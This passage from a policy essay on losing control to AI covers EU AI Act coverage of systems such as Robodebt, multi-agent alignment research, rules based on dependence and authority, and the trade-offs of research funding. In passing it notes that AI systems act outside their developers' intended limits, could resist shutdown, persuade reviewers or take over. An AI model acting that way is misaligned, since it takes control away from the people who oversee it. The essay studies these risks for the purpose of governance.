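| Dutch risk-scoring model | Probably, because it learned from data | Yes, assessing claims for public benefits |
| Amazon's purchasing software | Yes | No |
| Amazon's staffing software | Probably | Only if it assigns tasks by behaviour or personal traits |
| Southwest's SkySolver | Unclear | Probably not |
| Knight's trading program and the selling program of 2010 | Probably not | No |

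Under the Act, an AI system has to "infer" how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows rules written by people, such as a program that calculates an average from a survey. Robodebt's formula would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though officials used it for a purpose on the list. But the guidelines include expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. A fraud-detection program with enough rules might fall inside or outside the definition. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written by lawyers for Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the Commission's examples. The guidelines aren't binding, as *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide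 clarity*, by the civil liberties group ICCL, points out, so regulators could still read the definition more broadly.

One of the Commission's tests is particularly unsuitable for identifying systems that organisations depend on. Under the guidelines, many years of established use can be a sign that a system does only basic data processing and so isn't AI. But the longer an organisation uses a program, the fewer of its staff remember how to work without it.

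The list also means that Amazon's staffing software would fall more clearly under the Act if Amazon answered its warehouse managers' complaints by having the software factor in each worker's strength. Oddly, the Act might not cover software that moved workers around without using any information about them.

Wider coverage might not have prevented these failures. The Act would not have changed the strict recovery rules that ruined Dutch parents, and Robodebt's designers had already ignored one legal warning.

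The rules for general-purpose models also have a gap. The Act doesn't apply to tests of a model before its release unless they take place in real-world conditions. It isn't obvious how this exception applies to a test that enters real-world conditions by mistake, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did in 2026.

### The case for different research

Most alignment research asks how one AI system can serve one person or organisation. Critch and Krueger call this single/single delegation and distinguish it from three more complicated arrangements:

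- one person uses several systems, as when a retailer has separate programs for buying, pricing and staffing;
- several people share one system, as when rival departments rely on the same model;
- several people use several systems, as in a financial market.

Critch and Krueger think that a powerful system is unlikely to serve a single owner for long. Outsiders will want a share of it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, while competitors try to build something similar. So there may be many systems serving many users soon after researchers learn to align one system with one user.

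Success in alignment could then do harm. Suppose a breakthrough makes AI agents so reliable that thousands of firms start using them. Each agent does what its owner wants, but nobody has studied how the agents will affect one another. Without the breakthrough, the firms would have started using them later or not at all. Critch and Krueger compare this scenario to the 2010 flash crash in the stock market.

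Critch and Krueger also consider a more hopeful view, that people can manage such interactions by agreement, without new technical research. For example, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger don't try to settle whether people would cooperate as well over AI, but they argue that it is wise to prepare in case people don't.

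Their argument supports adding research on interactions more than it supports cutting alignment research. They call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite", because people who can't get one system to serve one person are unlikely to manage many systems serving many people. They decline to rank their 29 research directions. Three are most relevant to losses of control without a strategic opponent.

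**Handing over control.** Switching off a self-driving car in traffic, or an aircraft in flight, could kill people. Critch and Krueger want general methods for a system to pass its work safely to people or to another system. Developers could train a system to reach a state from which a person can take over. But a method that works for a car and its driver might fail for automated air traffic control, where many controllers would have to coordinate to take over. Regular handover drills might also keep people's skills from fading through lack of practice, which worried Bainbridge.

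**Sharing control.** Two rival institutes might each let the other stop its system, much as some programs run only after several people enter passwords. This could make each less afraid of the other's recklessness. However, anyone able to shut down a system that society depends on could threaten to do so. Critch and Krueger count this as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

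Critch and Krueger propose looking for economic and social roles in which nobody has much to gain by replacing the person. They illustrate the problem with Alice, an imaginary business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her rivals hire specialists to push their pages up the search results, so she lets a specialist firm design the layout, then choose the headlines, and eventually write every post. The search for roles that avoid this is the research most relevant to gradual disempowerment, but it is at an early stage, and the only simple example they offer is a game that rewards players for being human.

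*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives another reason to spread research more widely. It lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AGI takes over, someone misuses aligned AGI, countries go to war to stop a rival from building AGI, many smaller harms accumulate, or people gradually hand power to AI that does what each of them asks. These depend on substantially different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. Technical alignment would mainly prevent the takeover by misaligned AGI. But most of the five scenarios involve AGI, so they are a better argument for more varied research on general AI than for a shift to narrow systems.

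Kulveit and colleagues' proposed remedies for gradual disempowerment include measuring human influence in the economy, culture and politics, and studying how to align whole social systems, according to The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment*. Measurement seems the best place to start, since surveys of AI adoption can't show whether human control is eroding or how fast.

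### Rules based on dependence and authority

Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers look beyond a model's abilities to where people use it, what it can act on, and what it has permission to do. They give this advice because researchers don't yet understand well which abilities or tendencies lead to loss of control. For example, a program that summarises invoices doesn't need to pay them, so its owner can withhold permission to make payments without knowing how capable the program is. Their recommendation concerns advanced AI, but the same questions apply to a simple formula.

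A rule could use two thresholds of this kind. An authority threshold would apply when a system's decisions affect many people or large sums of money and take effect unless somebody intervenes. A dependence threshold would compare the time people would need to resume essential work without the system to the time that work can stop before serious harm begins. If a hospital can manage for one day without a new rota but needs three days to make one by hand, it has a two-day gap.

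Robodebt and MiDAS would have crossed a sensible authority threshold because they raised debts or accused people of fraud in large numbers. Knight's program would have too. Southwest would have crossed the dependence threshold because its schedulers couldn't run a normal timetable by hand. Amazon's purchasing software might cross both, but shoppers can buy elsewhere, so a government could reasonably leave that risk to the company.

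Past either threshold, an organisation might have four duties.

1. **Set limits in advance.** A limit should stop the system by itself, as the Chicago exchange's did in 2010 and Knight's did not.
2. **Test the fallback.** The organisation should regularly do some of the work without the system and record how much it can manage.
3. **Allow overrides without penalty.** Managers should not set targets for how rarely staff disagree with the software. If they want reasons, they can ask for them in a random sample of cases, including those where staff accepted the software's decision.
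4. **Accept appeals to an outside body.** That body should be able to rule on the method as well as the individual case. After a certain number of rulings against the same method, the agency would have to stop using it or defend it in open court. Australia's tribunal forced neither, however often it ruled against averaging.

Testing the fallback need not be expensive. Suppose software decides 10,000 claims a week, and a person takes half an hour to decide one. Doing 1 per cent of the claims by hand would take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. If the agency chose these claims at random and the staff couldn't see the software's answers, it would also learn how often they disagreed with it. But deciding every claim without the software would take 5,000 hours a week, or 125 people working 40 hours each, so the agency would also need a plan for which claims could wait.

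These duties would work best together. Reviewers need time and independent information to make good use of a right to override, and an appeal achieves little unless the organisation can do the work another way.

Thresholds like these have practical problems. Regulators can estimate computing power from a developer's records, whereas they can measure dependence only by asking what would happen if a system stopped. A badly drafted rule might cover every payroll program in the country. Critch and Krueger warn that organisations may settle just below a published threshold, as drivers tend to drive close to the speed limit, and a company could split one system into several to stay below it. Other laws have similar problems. In the United States, for example, some environmental rules apply only to farms above a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage.

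A more serious weakness of rules based on dependence is that they take effect late, when an organisation already relies heavily on a system and withdrawing it is hard. Regulators can apply a capability threshold before anyone uses a model, which matters if the model could copy itself or if its developer plans to publish the weights. Rules based on dependence should therefore supplement capability thresholds, not replace them.

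### The case for leaving priorities alone

Highly capable general systems already exist, and some have acted outside the limits their developers thought were in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also raises the concern that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. People may then struggle to check whether the oversight works. If a highly capable general system escaped everyone's control, people might never regain it, whereas nearly all the local losses of control to narrow systems ended.

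Few people work on the safety of advanced AI compared with the number who build it, and these safety researchers' skills are hard to replace. Someone who can detect deception in a language model would be wasted on designing an appeals process, which a good administrative lawyer could do better. There may also be a reason not to move researchers now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument, which they attribute to supporters of an AGI race, that alignment research becomes more productive as models improve, because researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones and use AI to help with the work.

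Regulators and courts also already oversee narrow systems. They penalised Knight and Southwest and ended Robodebt. The Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If that is true of advanced AI, it is even more plausible for Robodebt, whose main fault was a basic legal error, so more technical research would have done little for its victims.

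These are strong arguments against taking many researchers away from general AI, but a weaker defence of present governance. Existing law did end Robodebt, but only after more than three years, and competition law may not cover pricing programs that keep prices high without an agreement. Critch and Krueger point out that "just turn it off" can fail because a system resists, or because it is so deeply embedded in something like food distribution that no government could do without it. Alignment research deals with resistance but not with this dependence.

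Better governance of narrow systems would also take few people and little money from alignment research. Tribunals and fallback drills mostly need lawyers, caseworkers and schedulers, and the agencies and companies that use the software can pay for them. The two efforts do compete for the attention of legislators, who may pass only one substantial AI law in several years.

### When would moving a tenth of the budget pay?

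A funder choosing between the two risks can at least work out what the choice depends on. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people permanently lose control to a highly capable general system this century, and the funder spends its entire budget on reducing that risk. Moving a tenth of the budget to preventing a permanent, worldwide loss of control to systems without general intelligence would raise the first risk by one fiftieth, from 10 to 10.2 per cent, and reduce the second by one twentieth. The second risk would change by a larger proportion because hardly anyone has worked on it yet.

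Call the risk without generality *p*. If both kinds of loss are equally bad, moving the money pays when

0.05 × *p* > 0.02 × 10%

which means that *p* must be greater than 4 per cent. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise in the risk from general systems | Fall in the risk without generality | *p* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% of its value | 5% of its value | 4% |
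| Losses without generality are half as bad | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Regulators already do most of the useful work | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| The new work also restores half the lost protection against general systems | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The historical cases don't justify putting *p* as high as 4 per cent. None came close to a permanent loss for humanity, although a few dramatic failures can't rule one out. On the starting figures, a funder who put *p* at 1 per cent should not change the budget. In any case, the result applies only to the first tenth, because each further tenth would probably take money from more valuable alignment research and spend it on less urgent work on narrow systems.

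The bottom row of the table suggests choosing new work by how much of the lost protection against general systems it would restore. If it restored all of it, moving the money would be worthwhile however small *p* was, as long as it wasn't zero. Research on safe handovers, or on how AI agents affect one another, may come fairly close to this because it is useful with or without AGI. Redesigning a benefits appeals process would not come close, but it could still be well worth doing because the calculation leaves out temporary and local harm. A welfare agency should pay for that work.

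### What people with different views could support

Limits on permissions, automatic stops, tested fallback capacity and independent investigation of failures make sense on all four views. People who fear a strategic machine would want it to start with as little access as possible and society to be able to switch it off. If Wiener is right about speed, a stop set in advance may be the only one that works in time. Fallback capacity preserves the bargaining power that people lose in gradual disempowerment. Those who think people will remain in control already recommend most of these measures, partly to build resilience.

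Much of this is already in the Singapore document, whose ten principles for managing AI agents include giving an agent the least access it needs, being able to interrupt it, and keeping groups of agents stable. Its contributors accept that some principles are much easier to apply than others. Researchers are still working on methods for groups of agents, which is another reason to do the work Critch and Krueger recommend.

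Protecting overrides and appeals would help less against a superintelligence, which could presumably persuade a reviewer or judge to side with it. Someone who worries only about superintelligence could still support these measures because they are fair to claimants and workers. Slowing development of the most capable models would appeal most to people with that worry, but it would also give institutions more time to adapt.

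Other measures make sense mainly on one view.

| Measure | View that supports it | Main objection from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI | Only general intelligence can take control | It would leave narrow systems in use and give up large benefits |
| Strict limits on self-copying machines, however simple | Narrower abilities are enough | No machine can yet copy itself from raw materials |
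| Taxes or limits on AI to keep institutions dependent on human work | Competition and dependence erode control | A country that acted alone might fall behind |
| Putting resilience ahead of limits on model development | People and institutions remain in control | Resilience is little help after an irreversible loss |

The views conflict most sharply over models whose developers publish the weights. The Singapore contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A hospital that fears depending on one supplier might want a copy it can run itself, as part of its fallback capacity. Someone who fears a strategic agent would count a capable model that nobody can recall among the worst outcomes. Developers might satisfy both by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which the Singapore contributors consider the hardest safeguard to remove after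 release.
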